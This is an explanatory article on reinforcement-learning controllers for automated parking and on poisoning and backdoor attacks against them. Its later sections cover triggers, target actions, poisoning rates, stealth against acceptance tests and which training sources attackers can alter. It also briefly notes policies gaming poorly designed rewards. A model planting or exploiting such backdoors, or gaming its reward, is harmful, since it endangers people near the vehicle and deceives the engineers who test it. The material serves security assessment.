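# End-to-end reinforcement learning for driving and automated parking, and its exposure to poisoned training

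## What end-to-end control, reinforcement learning and poisoning are

An end-to-end driving controller is a neural network that turns data from a car's sensors into steering and speed commands. Engineers can train one by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the actions that score well. It learns to drive from the environment and the scores rather than from hand-written rules, so a person who can alter the environment or the scores can change how it drives. Security researchers call such tampering poisoning. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen cue appears.

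A car has stopped just past an empty bay in a car park, with a parked car on each side of the bay and a wall at the back. The controller has to reverse the car into the bay.

### The manoeuvre as a decision problem

The controller works in time steps, say ten a second. At each step it receives an *observation*: images from the rear camera, distances from a lidar (a sensor that measures range with laser pulses), or features that other software computes from them. It then outputs an *action*, usually a steering angle and a speed or acceleration. The function from observations to actions is the *policy*, written π. Often π gives probabilities over actions, so from the same spot a half-trained policy might steer left 70% of the time and right 30%, which is one way of exploring.

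An observation contains less than the *state*, which is the full situation, including the car's position, angle and speed, the positions of neighbouring cars, and whether a child is walking up behind one of them. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) notes that sensor limits can keep part of the state out of the observation. A single camera frame does not show the car's speed, so designers often feed in several recent frames together.

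After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a number that somebody had to choose. A crude scheme for the bay would be 100 for coming to rest inside the lines, −100 for touching anything (either of which ends the attempt), and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 100 adds about 60.5 to the return if it arrives 50 steps from now, and about 36.6 if it arrives after 100 steps. Parking slowly therefore lowers the return, even though no rule forbids it.

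The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the policy keeps driving. Suppose that from the starting spot the policy parks nine times in ten, for a return of 60.5, and scrapes a neighbouring car once in ten, for a return of −60.5, each time at the 50-step mark. The value is then 0.9 × 60.5 − 0.1 × 60.5, or 48.4. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a and then follows the policy. It lets a learning algorithm compare actions from the same position, such as full left lock and straight back.

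All of this fits into one object, the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ):

- S is the set of states, every arrangement of car, neighbours and wall.
- A is the set of actions, every steering angle and speed on offer.
- R is the reward function, the scoring rule with its 100 and −100.
- T is the transition dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the present one and the action: with the wheel at this angle and the car at this speed, where is the car a tenth of a second later?
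- γ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Some authors write P instead of T. A reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the tuple it is given. If somebody has changed R or T, even a flawless algorithm will find the best policy for the changed problem.

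### What each kind of training learns from

In *online* reinforcement learning the policy learns while acting. The car attempts the bay thousands of times and hits the wall on many of them, hence the simulator. In *offline* reinforcement learning nobody drives during training. The algorithm gets a fixed set of recorded steps, each with its reward, and works out a policy from those. Demontis and colleagues point to the trade-off: offline learning avoids unsafe trial actions but can limit exploration outside the recorded data. (The word has a second use. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, call an agent offline when it receives the whole Markov decision process and plans in it.)

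*Imitation learning* uses no reward. An expert parks the car a few hundred times, and the recording becomes a list of state-action pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, as *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The network learns to reproduce the action that goes with each state, so it would also copy a clumsy driver's mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning can still use a clumsy driver's recordings, because the rewards mark the clumsy parts.

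*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) lists imitation and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent end-to-end approaches. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, judge reinforcement learning the less dominant of the two. They also explain that when a policy trained only by imitation drifts off the expert's line, it enters states that are rare in the training data, and its errors compound. If the expert never ends up crooked in a parking bay, for example, the policy has no example of how to straighten out, whereas a reinforcement learner often ends up crooked during training and is rewarded for recovering. Guan and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most useful for learning such recoveries, in addition to imitation rather than as a replacement for it.

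### Modular systems, end-to-end policies and a loose word

The older way to build the parking controller is as a *modular system*. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which sensors collect raw data, localisation works out where the car is, and perception finds objects and free space, followed by prediction, planning and control. For the bay, perception would pass on two boxes for the neighbouring cars and a rectangle for the gap. The planner would turn those into a curve, and the controller would convert the curve into wheel angles. If the car clips its neighbour, an engineer can check the log to see whether the box was in the wrong place or the curve was too tight. Engineers can also replace one stage without changing the others.

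The stages have their own drawbacks. In examples from Guan and colleagues, engineers tune the perception stage for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and the planner loses information the sensors captured because it works from delayed or simplified summaries. An *end-to-end policy* removes the hand-written interfaces between stages. Engineers train one network to turn sensor data into a control command or a short path, and they train all of it for the final driving task.

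Plenty of work labelled end-to-end does not meet this strict definition. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) begins with the mapping of raw sensory inputs to driving actions, then adds a later family called "modular end-to-end". Guan and colleagues call the term "overloaded". Their definition allows detailed maps, route commands and goal points as inputs, and it includes systems with internal perception and prediction parts, as long as the planning objective couples them.

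The term "end-to-end" can be applied loosely. Demontis and colleagues list *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) under attacks on end-to-end driving. The policy in that paper drives in a simple racing game. It observes a stack of the last four top-down grey-scale views of the track, which the researchers liken to simplified lidar data. A real car has no camera above it, so other software would have to produce that view.

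Checking what enters and leaves the network is a safer way to judge a claim about end-to-end control than relying on the label. Security results depend on these inputs and outputs, because changing a number in a processed feature does not prove that any object in a car park would produce that number.

### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

The table sorts the attacks by what the attacker touches and by what happens in the bay.

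| Attack | What the attacker alters | Parking with no cue present | Parking with the attacker's cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attack | The inputs of a finished policy | Normal | Wrong |
| Poisoning that lowers performance | The training | Poor, in no particular way | There is no cue |
| Poisoning that teaches another policy everywhere | The training | The attacker's way, every time | There is no cue |
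| Backdoor | The training, and usually the scene later on | Normal | The attacker's chosen action |

A *test-time attack* and a backdoor look the same to the driver, because the car parks well until something appears in view, but only the backdoor requires tampering with the network's training. Buddareddygari and colleagues demonstrated a test-time attack on an untampered policy by computing a pattern for a small rectangle fixed to the ground. Within 25 time steps, the pattern steered the car towards a place they had picked in advance, and one of their examples is an unintended self-parking. Random patterns in the same rectangle had little effect. The attack needed full knowledge of the policy because the pattern exploits that particular network's weaknesses. To create a backdoor, the attacker first picks a cue, almost arbitrarily, and then trains the network to misbehave when the cue appears.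 A network with clean training has no special reaction to that cue.

*Poisoning that lowers performance* makes the car park badly. Demontis and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the learned policy and whose only action is to flip the sign of the reward occasionally, when the environment reaches a chosen state. In the car park, some successful parking attempts would score −100. The damage can be severe, but a routine acceptance test should catch a car that keeps missing the bay.

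Demontis and colleagues give an example of *poisoning that teaches another policy everywhere*: a car that learns to drive on the left in a country that drives on the right. Rakhsha and colleagues define this kind of attack formally. Their attacker alters rewards, transition dynamics or both until the target policy scores higher than every other policy by a set margin, and larger changes count against the attacker. They conclude that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions. However, their attacker knows the original rewards and dynamics in full. The author of a parking simulator could know at least the dynamics, but an outsider usually would not. Because the car follows the attacker's policy in every bay, ordinary testing would reveal the change unless the testers measure something that policy also does well.

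A *backdoor* is designed to pass those tests, so the car parks properly until the cue appears. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoors in its taxonomy as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the test data, though it adds that an attacker can also mount them by altering source code. In automated parking, this means that somebody tampers with the training and somebody later puts the cue in the car park. The second step isn't always necessary. Demontis and colleagues report work on cues that arise from ordinary interaction between the agent and its environment, in which case the attacker only has to wait. They also list a related attack, poisoning that spoils behaviour only in certain states, such as at every roundabout, without an added cue.

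### The five quantities that describe a backdoor

The *trigger* is the cue. Formally, it is a function δ that takes a normal state s and returns δ(s), the same state with the cue added. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) used a checkerboard of 6 by 6 pixels at the top of each image. For a simulated car with 16 lidar readings of nearby vases, it set four readings to signal a vase in front, behind, to the left and to the right. That environment contains only one vase, so no arrangement of its objects could produce the trigger, by accident or on purpose. A trigger can also be behaviour, such as an opponent standing still in the competitive games of *BACKDOORL* (2021). In a car park, it could be a sticker on the wall or a neighbouring car that stops halfway out of its bay.

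The *target action*, a⁺, is what the attacker wants the vehicle to do when the trigger appears, for instance "wheels straight, full speed back". The *poisoning rate*, β, is the share of training steps or samples that the attacker alters. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) reports successful attacks with as little as 0.025% of the training data altered, or 250 steps in a million. Higher rates tend to make an attack more harmful and less stealthy, as *BACKDOORL* found.

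The *attack success rate* is how often the policy takes the target action when the trigger is present:

attack success rate = triggered steps with action a⁺ ÷ all triggered steps

When a policy chooses among a few discrete actions, the success rate can be found by counting. Steering angles are continuous, and no policy will hit a target of 30 degrees exactly. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the distance between the action taken and the target action, using whichever component, such as steering or speed, is further off. Converting these distances into a success rate requires choosing a tolerance, and a larger tolerance makes the attack look more successful.

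A high rate need not mean a crash, either. At ten steps a second, one wrong action lasts a tenth of a second, and the policy may correct it on the next step. The SleeperNets paper suggests that its Bitcoin-trading agent lost little from a triggered trade because it could reverse the position the following day.

*Benign return* is the return that the poisoned policy earns with no trigger present. Researchers compare it with the return of a policy trained by the same algorithm in a clean environment, and they consider the attack stealthy if the gap is small. The attack success rate means little without this comparison. When Rathbun, Amato and Oprea ran a version of TrojDRL on a car-racing game with a large reward change, the policy took the target action in 73.0% of triggered cases but kept only 26.6% of the clean return, so any test drive would have exposed it. With a smaller reward change,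 it kept 96.2% of the return, but the success rate fell to 18.1%. Results under the large change also varied greatly from run to run, so a single percentage can be a poor summary of an attack.

### A short history

Neural networks steered from camera images long before deep learning. Guan and colleagues trace this work from ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, a convolutional network that learned from human driving and became the modern reference point. Reinforcement learning came later, in systems such as CIRL, which combined it with imitation. Most attacks on reinforcement learning came from earlier work on classifiers. In the timeline of Demontis and colleagues, the first backdoor that made a classifier mislabel anything carrying a trigger appeared in 2017, as did the first test-time attacks on reinforcement learning agents and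 the first poisoning of their training. Poisoning aimed at particular states followed in 2018. Kiourti and colleagues then applied the backdoor to reinforcement learning in a preprint of March 2019 (the timeline lists it under 2020). Their agents played Atari games, and existing backdoor defences for classifiers did not work on them.

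## How an end-to-end policy turns sensor data into steering and speed

To build a controller that reverses a car into a parking bay, a designer has to choose the network's inputs, internal representation and outputs, the reward, the learning algorithm, and a method for transferring the trained policy from a simulator to a car. *ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices for a camera-based policy that was then run on a Changan CS55, an ordinary passenger car. Other groups chose differently at nearly every step, and comparing their results helps show which choices matter.

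### From camera images to a map of the ground

The ParkingWorld policy receives a marked target slot, which it does not choose itself, and images from cameras around the car. In the closely related system described in *REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user selects a slot on a surround-view image, and odometry (an estimate of position from the car's own motion) tracks that slot while the car moves.

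Parking depends on distances along the ground, which are hard to judge from a fisheye image. The first part of the network therefore turns the images into a bird's-eye-view grid that extends 10 m from the car in each direction. It uses a standard technique, Lift-Splat-Shoot, which spreads the features of each image region along the line of sight and then projects them onto a flat plane. Three sub-networks use this grid to predict occupancy (which cells contain something solid), the parking slots in view, and the target slot. During training, the simulator supplies the correct maps and the sub-networks learn to match them. The *actor*, the part that drives, receives the grid features and the features behind all three predictions.

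A network like this is end-to-end only in the looser sense that Guan and colleagues allow, because it contains perception parts. Those parts seem hard to do without. Li and colleagues trained REAP, which has nearly the same architecture, without the map-prediction tasks in the actor. Success on standard slots in simulation fell from 83.5% to 23.0%, and collisions rose from 11.5% to 71.5%. The network did not learn where the walls were from the reward alone within their training budget.

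Of the five methods discussed here, only ParkingWorld and REAP start from images. *SEG-Parking* (Yang, Peng and Ma, 2025) starts from lidar and reduces each scan to a list of distances to the nearest obstacle at fixed angles. It adds the car's speed and acceleration, and its position and heading relative to the target. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* (Yang, Peng and Ma, 2026) uses much the same inputs. Both methods need a localisation system to supply the relative position. The policy in *CoPark* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes input further removed from the sensors, a structured list containing the car's own state, its eight nearest neighbours as boxes, map lines and the slot position.

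### One manoeuvre, step by step

ParkingWorld's actor outputs two numbers at each step, a steering angle δ and a signed velocity v, which is negative in reverse. The simulator then moves the car with a single-track model, also called a bicycle model because it merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Diffusion-Refined Planner with Reinforcement Learning Priors for Space-Constrained Parking*, write one step of such a model like this, with (x, y) the centre of the rear axle, θ the heading and L the wheelbase:

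x′ = x + v cos θ · Δt

y′ = y + v sin θ · Δt

θ′ = θ + (v / L) tan δ · Δt

Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m that reverses at 0.8 m/s with its wheels turned by 0.5 rad, or about 29 degrees. In a step of 0.1 s it moves 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 m. It turns by (0.8 / 2.8) × tan 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0156 rad, which is about 0.9 degrees. If the policy holds the same action, the steps add up:

| Steps | Time | Distance back along the original heading | Distance sideways, towards the bay | Change of heading |
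|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.08 m | 0.00 m | 0.9° |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.80 m | 0.06 m | 8.9° |
| 25 | 2.5 s | 1.95 m | 0.37 m | 22.4° |
| 50 | 5 s | 3.62 m | 1.46 m | 44.7° |

After 50 steps the car has travelled 4 m along an arc and turned about 45 degrees. The rear axle follows a circle of radius L / tan δ, or 5.1 m, and a quarter turn would take 101 steps.

Small steering errors add up over a manoeuvre. If the wheels are turned to 0.45 rad instead of 0.5, an error of less than 3 degrees, the same 50 steps turn the car by only 39.5 degrees and leave it about 15 cm short sideways. REAP's tests include a mechanical parking slot 2.1 m wide with side panels, and the test car is about 1.9 m wide, which leaves roughly 10 cm on each side. With this error, a policy that computed the whole manoeuvre once and drove it without new images would hit a panel, but a policy that receives new images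 at every step can correct the error while it is still small.

### Controls, tokens and paths as outputs

ParkingWorld and REAP output continuous values. For each value, the actor produces a bell-shaped probability distribution with a mean and a spread. The system samples from this distribution during training, and Yu and colleagues use its mean for testing.

A policy that samples actions from a bell curve can be too imprecise for a tight space, where the good actions may form a narrow band with bad ones right beside it. In one narrow scene, Jiang and colleagues found that about 4% of a trained policy's samples were still actions that would force extra gear changes. They kept the policy and added a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from a sample in small steps, to refine each action. In their two-dimensional simulator, this raised success on the hardest scenes from 43.2% to 65.9%,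 and overall success from 75.5% to 85.9%. All the methods in that test could also finish with a shortcut from a rule-based planner, so their success was not due to the learned part alone.

The other designs choose from a fixed grid of actions. SEG-Parking combines 11 levels of acceleration, 11 steering angles and 2 gears into 242 possible actions. CoPark combines 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles into 91. A coarse grid limits how precisely the car can stop. When Wei and colleagues scored the same CoPark runs under tighter definitions of success, the success rate fell from 84.7% (within 0.8 m and 10 degrees) to 62.3% (0.4 m and 6 degrees) and then to 28.4% (0.2 m and 4 degrees). They attributed the last drop to the action grid.

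In the quantised-action method, the policy outputs a short path rather than a control. It picks one of 24 tokens, a decoder turns the token into a sequence of waypoints, and a conventional controller steers along them. The decoder also takes the current situation as input, because 24 fixed paths would be too few, so the same token can produce different curves in different places. When Yang and colleagues removed this input, success fell from 96.5% to 5.6%. Increasing the vocabulary to 36 tokens raised success slightly, to 97.9%, but with 48 tokens it dropped to 90.3%, presumably because 360 recorded episodes are too few to estimate a value for each token.

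### What the reward pays for

ParkingWorld's reward combines payments for the outcome with small payments along the way. A simplified version, which keeps the published weights but leaves out the time cost and the penalty for driving out of the area, looks like this for one step:

r = 0.1 × (50 · parked − 50 · hit + 10 · overlap gain − 0.3 · (1 − c) − 0.3 · stalled − 3 · timeout)

"Parked", "hit", "stalled" and "timeout" are each 1 if the event happens on that step and 0 if it does not. Parking requires more than 90% overlap between car and slot. The overlap gain compares the present overlap with the best one so far. The clearance c is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, capped at 1, and the car counts as stalled if it moves less than 1 cm in a step. Three invented attempts, without discounting, score as follows:

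| Attempt | Calculation inside the bracket | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Good: reaches 92% overlap in 60 steps, the last 20 with 0.4 m clearance | 50 + 9.2 − 3.6 = 55.6 | 5.56 |
| Bad: reaches 30% overlap, spends 10 steps with 0.2 m clearance, then hits a car | −50 + 3.0 − 2.4 = −49.4 | −4.94 |
| Idle: stands still in open space until time runs out at 120 steps | −36 − 3 = −39 | −3.90 |

The stall penalty keeps a half-trained policy from learning to stand still. Without it, an idle attempt would lose only 0.3 in reward, and trying to park would give a higher average reward only for a policy that succeeds at least 44% of the time. A half-trained policy's success rate is well below that, so it would get more reward by never moving. With the penalty, the break-even success rate is about 10%.

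Li and colleagues warn that a reward for getting closer to the slot can teach the car to shuffle between forward and reverse to collect the reward. REAP instead gives a bonus, once per episode, when the car reaches a position from which a rule-based planner can find a path into the slot. Without this bonus, success in simulation fell from 83.5% to 76.5%. REAP also bases the size of its collision penalty on how much of the predicted path lies inside an obstacle, because a fixed penalty would be the same for a scrape and a head-on crash.

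SEG-Parking rewards the car at every step for being near the slot, using exp(−λ × distance / starting distance). As written, the formula gives a car stopped beside the slot the same reward as one at the same distance that is still moving in. This probably does little harm, because the policy learns from recordings of a planner that does park, and a separate penalty applies whenever the policy's action strays too far from the planner's. That penalty makes the method partly imitation learning.

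### Actor, critic and the soft actor-critic algorithm

ParkingWorld and REAP both learn with soft actor-critic, usually shortened to SAC. It trains the actor together with a *critic*, a second network that estimates the expected return Q(s, a). "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy exploring. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The actor drives one step. A replay memory stores the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and a flag d, which is 1 if the episode ended.
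2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps, 32 by default in ParkingWorld. Many of them come from older versions of the policy.
3. For each stored step, the current actor proposes an action a′ for the next state, and the algorithm computes a target for the critic: y = r + γ(1 − d)[min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)].
4. The critic shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards y, by reducing the squared difference between them.
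5. The actor shifts towards actions with a higher Q, by reducing α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a)).
6. The algorithm adjusts α, the weight of the randomness bonus, to hold the policy near a chosen level of randomness.

Training uses two critics, each with a slowly updated copy, and the target uses the lower of the two copies' estimates. A single critic tends to overestimate the value of some actions by chance, and the actor then shifts towards those actions.

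Suppose the car gains a little overlap and receives a reward of 0.02. The two critics estimate the next action's value at 3.1 and 2.9, and the target uses the lower estimate. With γ at 0.99, α at 0.1 and log π at −1.2, the target is 0.02 + 0.99 × (2.9 + 0.12), or 3.01. If the step had ended in a collision instead, d would be 1, the terms after the reward would drop out, and the target would be about −5. Over many updates, this low value spreads back to the steps that led to the crash. The actor learns from the critics' estimates and never receives the reward directly.

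In both systems, the critic receives more accurate information than the actor. The actor uses features extracted from camera images, including any errors in them, because a real car has no other input. The critic receives the simulator's exact maps of obstacles, slots and target, which is possible because only the actor is used in the car after training. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the value estimates more stable, since a critic using images would have to infer whatever the cameras missed. It also makes the critic dependent on the simulator's maps, which it cannot check.

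In REAP, replacing SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) lowered the success rate from 83.5% to 51.5%, with the same inputs, network and training plan. PPO is a common method that learns only from fresh experience.

REAP's actor also gets guidance early in training. When a planner based on Reeds–Shepp curves (the shortest paths for a car that can drive forward and backward) finds a route from the car's position, the actor copies the planner's action. The probability of copying falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8,000 of 20,000 training epochs, after which the actor learns from the reward alone.

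### Learning from corrected failures

ParkingWorld starts from REAP's trained weights and mainly adds a way to use human help. A person watches the car from above in the simulator. When the policy hits something, runs out of time or leaves the area, the simulator rewinds to the last checkpoint, which is either the start of the episode or the point where the person last handed back control. The person then drives from there, using a mouse for speed and steering and a keyboard for direction, and may let the policy take over for parts of the attempt. Software calculates the steering angle and velocity that would have produced the car's movement, so human actions have the same form as the actor's.

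If the car reaches the slot, the replay memory stores the failed attempt and the correction together. If it doesn't, the person can retry or discard the attempt. The algorithm learns from pairs of steps, one from the failure and one from its correction, so a batch of 32 steps holds 16 pairs. Outside these corrected episodes, it pairs one ordinary policy step with one ordinary human step. SAC's equations are unchanged.

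This pairing gives human steps a lot of weight. If the ordinary memory held 9,500 policy steps and 500 human ones, the algorithm would draw each human step 19 times as often as each policy step. This is efficient when the human drives well, but anyone else who could write to the part of the memory that holds human steps would have the same influence on training.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect over 200 simulated trials per method:

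| Training | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP, no human help | 68.5% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Human help stored without pairing (ParkingHIL) | 72.0% | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Human help stored as failure and correction (ParkingWorld) | 88.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |

Human help alone added 3.5 points, and the organised version added another 16. Reinforcement learning results often vary between runs, and the published figures give no spread, so several training runs of each method would make the comparison more reliable. With longer training, performance can peak and then decline as corrections fill more of the memory. Yu and colleagues attribute this decline partly to the jerky actions that a mouse and keyboard produce.

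### Learning from recordings alone

SEG-Parking and the quantised-action method learn offline, from episodes recorded in CARLA, a driving simulator with hand-built scenes. For SEG-Parking, a rule-based planner drove 300 episodes, and each control step had a 20% chance of using a random action instead of the planner's. For the quantised-action method, an optimising planner drove 360 episodes, with random rotations of up to 2 degrees in its paths.

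Ordinary SAC fails on such data. The critic must rate actions that nobody recorded, some of its guesses come out far too high, and no trial drive ever corrects them. On the quantised-action recordings SAC parked the car in 0% of tests. Both methods therefore use conservative Q-learning, which adds this penalty to the critic's training:

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over candidate actions a′, and a is the recorded action. Suppose the recorded action has a value of 2 and the only two other candidates have values of 2 and 5. The penalty is then 5.1 − 2 = 3.1. If the value of the unrecorded action drops from 5 to 2, the penalty drops to 1.1. The critic therefore learns to rate an action highly only where the recordings support it.

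The gain over plain imitation depends on the recordings. On SEG-Parking's data, which contains many random actions, imitation parked the car in 60% to 67% of tests, while Yang and colleagues reached 92% to 98%. The gap was smaller on the quantised-action method's cleaner recordings, with 88.2% for imitation and 96.5% for the method. It was widest in two slots that were not targets in the recordings, where imitation on SEG-Parking's data fell to between 2% and 6% and SEG-Parking stayed above 91%. However, these slots were in the same car park, only a few bays further along.

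### From the simulator to a real car

A policy that learns from images learns what its simulator looks like. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by training REAP in three kinds of scenery and then running each policy on the same real car, 20 times each:

| Scenery used in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, with hand-built models | 79.5% | 0% |
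| Surfaces reconstructed from scans of real car parks | 76.0% | 45.0% |
| 3D Gaussian splatting from the same scans | 82.5% | 70.0% |

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured ellipsoids, then projects and blends them into a nearly photographic image. A person with a handheld scanner can capture a garage of about 100 spaces in 10 to 15 minutes. The difference between 45% and 70% is only five parking attempts out of 20, but the difference between 0 and 14 successes out of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. The simulated scores were all within seven points of each other and did not predict this gap.

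Good scenery alone isn't enough, so during training REAP's simulator also varies the exposure and style of the images, shifts the virtual cameras slightly, moves the marked target, and places up to three parked cars beside the slot. For the mechanical slot, it also models height, because the car's overhang has to pass above a low barrier that a flat map would show as a wall.

On the real CS55, the ParkingWorld network takes in images five times a second and outputs a target speed and steering angle. The single-track model extends these into a short path, which the system refreshes once a second. A conventional controller follows that path by sending torque, brake, gear and steering commands 50 times a second. The controller compensates for delays and for differences between the real car and the model, but it does not correct a badly chosen path.

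Yu and colleagues ran 20 real-world trials per method. ParkingWorld parked successfully in 16, timed out in 3, and had 1 near-collision, as judged by the driver. REAP succeeded in 11 and ParkingHIL in 13. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for ParkingWorld's 80% success rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so its lead over ParkingHIL could be due to chance. Li and colleagues' own tests of REAP included 100 trials, 20 at each of five sites. In total, REAP had 71 successes, 17 collisions, 8 timeouts and 4 boundary crossings. In the mechanical slot, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials.

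SEG-Parking, the quantised-action method and CoPark have results in simulation only.

| Method | Inputs | Action | Source of training experience | Success in simulation | Collisions in simulation | Real-car trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParkingWorld, Yu and colleagues | Camera images, marked slot | Steering angle and signed velocity | Scanned car parks, human corrections, REAP's weights | 88.0% | 4.0% | 20 |
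| REAP, Li and colleagues | Camera images, marked slot | Steering angle and signed velocity | Scanned car parks, rule-based planner | 83.5% (mechanical slot 70.0%) | 11.5% (mechanical slot 28.5%) | 100 |
| SEG-Parking, Yang and colleagues | Lidar distances, own motion, relative position | Acceleration, steering, gear | 300 recorded CARLA episodes | 92–98% | 0–4% | None |
| Quantised actions, Yang and colleagues | Lidar distances, own motion, relative position | One of 24 path tokens | 360 recorded CARLA episodes | 96.5% | 2.8% | None |
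| CoPark, Wei and colleagues | Own state, neighbours, map, slot, planner's command | One of 91 acceleration and steering pairs | Self-play, 4 billion simulated steps | 70–85% | 3–6% | None |

The results in the success column are not directly comparable because the methods define success differently. The two offline methods count a car as parked if it stops within 1.2 m and 15 degrees of the target, whereas ParkingWorld requires 90% overlap. CoPark's simulated cars are also smaller than almost any car on sale, at 3.2 m long and 1.4 m wide.

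Even the same policy gets different scores in different papers. REAP reached 83.5% in its own paper and 68.5% in the ParkingWorld comparison. Yu and colleagues point out that their test is stricter because it uses the mean action instead of a random sample, but this can't explain the whole drop, because Hybrid A*, a search-based planner that samples nothing, also fell from 67.5% to 55.5%. The test positions were probably harder too.

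### What changes on the road

A parking policy has a fixed goal a few metres away, but a road policy needs a route command, such as "turn left at the next junction", because the camera images alone do not show which way to go.

At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m in a 0.1 s step, compared with 8 cm in the parking example, and nearly 3 m between images taken five times a second. The single-track model also becomes unrealistic at this speed. With the wheels turned to 0.5 rad, it would still put the car on a circle of 5.1 m radius, at a sideways acceleration of almost 4 g, but ordinary tyres lose their grip at around 1 g. A road simulator has to model that loss of grip, or the policy will learn turns that no car can make.

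Many road policies output a path a few seconds long rather than controls, partly because good drivers differ. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns their average drives into it. Li and colleagues describe one system that avoids this, VADv2, which assigns probabilities to a large vocabulary of candidate paths so that left and right remain separate choices. A controller must still follow the chosen path, and the network may produce a path that the car cannot drive.

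Other road users are the largest change. REAP trained among parked cars, and the two offline methods add a single oncoming car. CoPark comes closer to traffic, with up to 32 vehicles in one car park, all driven by copies of the same policy, an arrangement called *self-play*. Each car starts with a plan computed as if nothing else moved, which makes the policy more likely to choose actions that follow it. As another car closes in, the plan loses influence, more over acceleration than over steering, so the car can brake or back off while staying lined up with its bay. With the published settings, a neighbour 2 m away that closes at 2 m/s cuts the plan's influence to 31% for acceleration and 71% for steering. In Wei and colleagues' tests, reducing the plan's influence more over steering than over acceleration lowered the success rate from 84.7% to 66.8%.

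Unlike parking developers, road developers have a great deal of recorded human driving, so they can first train a policy to imitate it and then improve that policy by reinforcement learning. RAD (2025) is the nearest road counterpart to ParkingWorld. Yu and colleagues describe RAD as the first large-scale system to train an end-to-end driving policy by reinforcement learning in Gaussian-splatting scenes, combined with imitation.

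A second group of road policies starts with reinforcement learning. GigaFlow (2025) trains by self-play among thousands of simulated vehicles, each with its own weighting of the reward, so one network can drive both cautiously and aggressively. CaRL (2025) uses PPO with a deliberately simple reward, and Wei and colleagues report that it matches or beats more elaborate methods on the standard driving benchmarks nuPlan and CARLA. Neither is strictly a sensor-to-control system.

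Wei and colleagues retrained GigaFlow and CaRL on CoPark's six car parks with the same computing budget, then tested them on layouts from a real car park, where the surrounding cars reacted to them. GigaFlow parked in 50.8% of episodes and collided in 3.8%, while CaRL parked in 45.0% and collided in 4.5%. These scores don't measure how well either recipe drives on a road. The ability to avoid other cars carried over to parking, with collision rates similar to CoPark's 4.1%, but both recipes mostly managed only bays that a car can enter in one sweep and did not learn to reverse in over several moves. Adding a precomputed plan to GigaFlow raised its success rate to 68.7% but its collision rate to 13.3%, because the plan did not account for nearby cars. Collisions fell to 3.9% only when the policy could follow the plan less closely as other cars approached.

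## Where the training experience comes from and who can alter it

The parking policies described so far learned from scanned car parks, recorded drives, human corrections and another policy's weights. In a commercial project, much of this material would come from other companies or public repositories, and anyone who handled it could have changed it. An assessor needs a list of these sources before judging whether a policy might carry a backdoor.

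For each source, the list should record who has *write access*, the ability to alter it, and which parts of a training step (observation, action, reward or transition) they can alter. It should also record who has *read access*, the ability to observe without altering, because some attacks adapt to the rewards the policy earns. Finally, it should record what trace a change would leave.

A practical way to trace the training experience is to start from the training script and follow everything it loads back to its origin. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme for this from software security. Developers take code and pretrained networks from public repositories and combine them with libraries. Someone then assembles the result, runs the training, packages the weights and deploys them. Vyas and colleagues date an infection from the earliest compromised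 stage. If someone tampers with a library in January and a developer trains a policy with it in June, the infection dates from January, and the logs of the June run may look normal.

The table lists the usual sources for a driving or parking policy, with the closest attack that researchers have demonstrated.

| Source | Who can write to it | What they can change | Trace | Closest demonstrated attack |
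|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built simulator | Its developers, and anyone who can alter the download | Observations and transitions, and rewards if the simulator computes them | Code that differs from the official release; actions that sometimes have the wrong effect | Backdoor carried from a simulator to a small real robot |
| Cloud training service | The provider's staff, and intruders on the rented machine | Everything, including the finished weights | Access logs, which the provider keeps | Game-playing agents whose whole training the attacker controlled |
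| Reconstructed scene | Whoever records, builds, edits or hosts it | Observations; transitions and rewards only if the obstacle map comes from the same files | Objects missing from the original photographs | Planted objects in rendered images |
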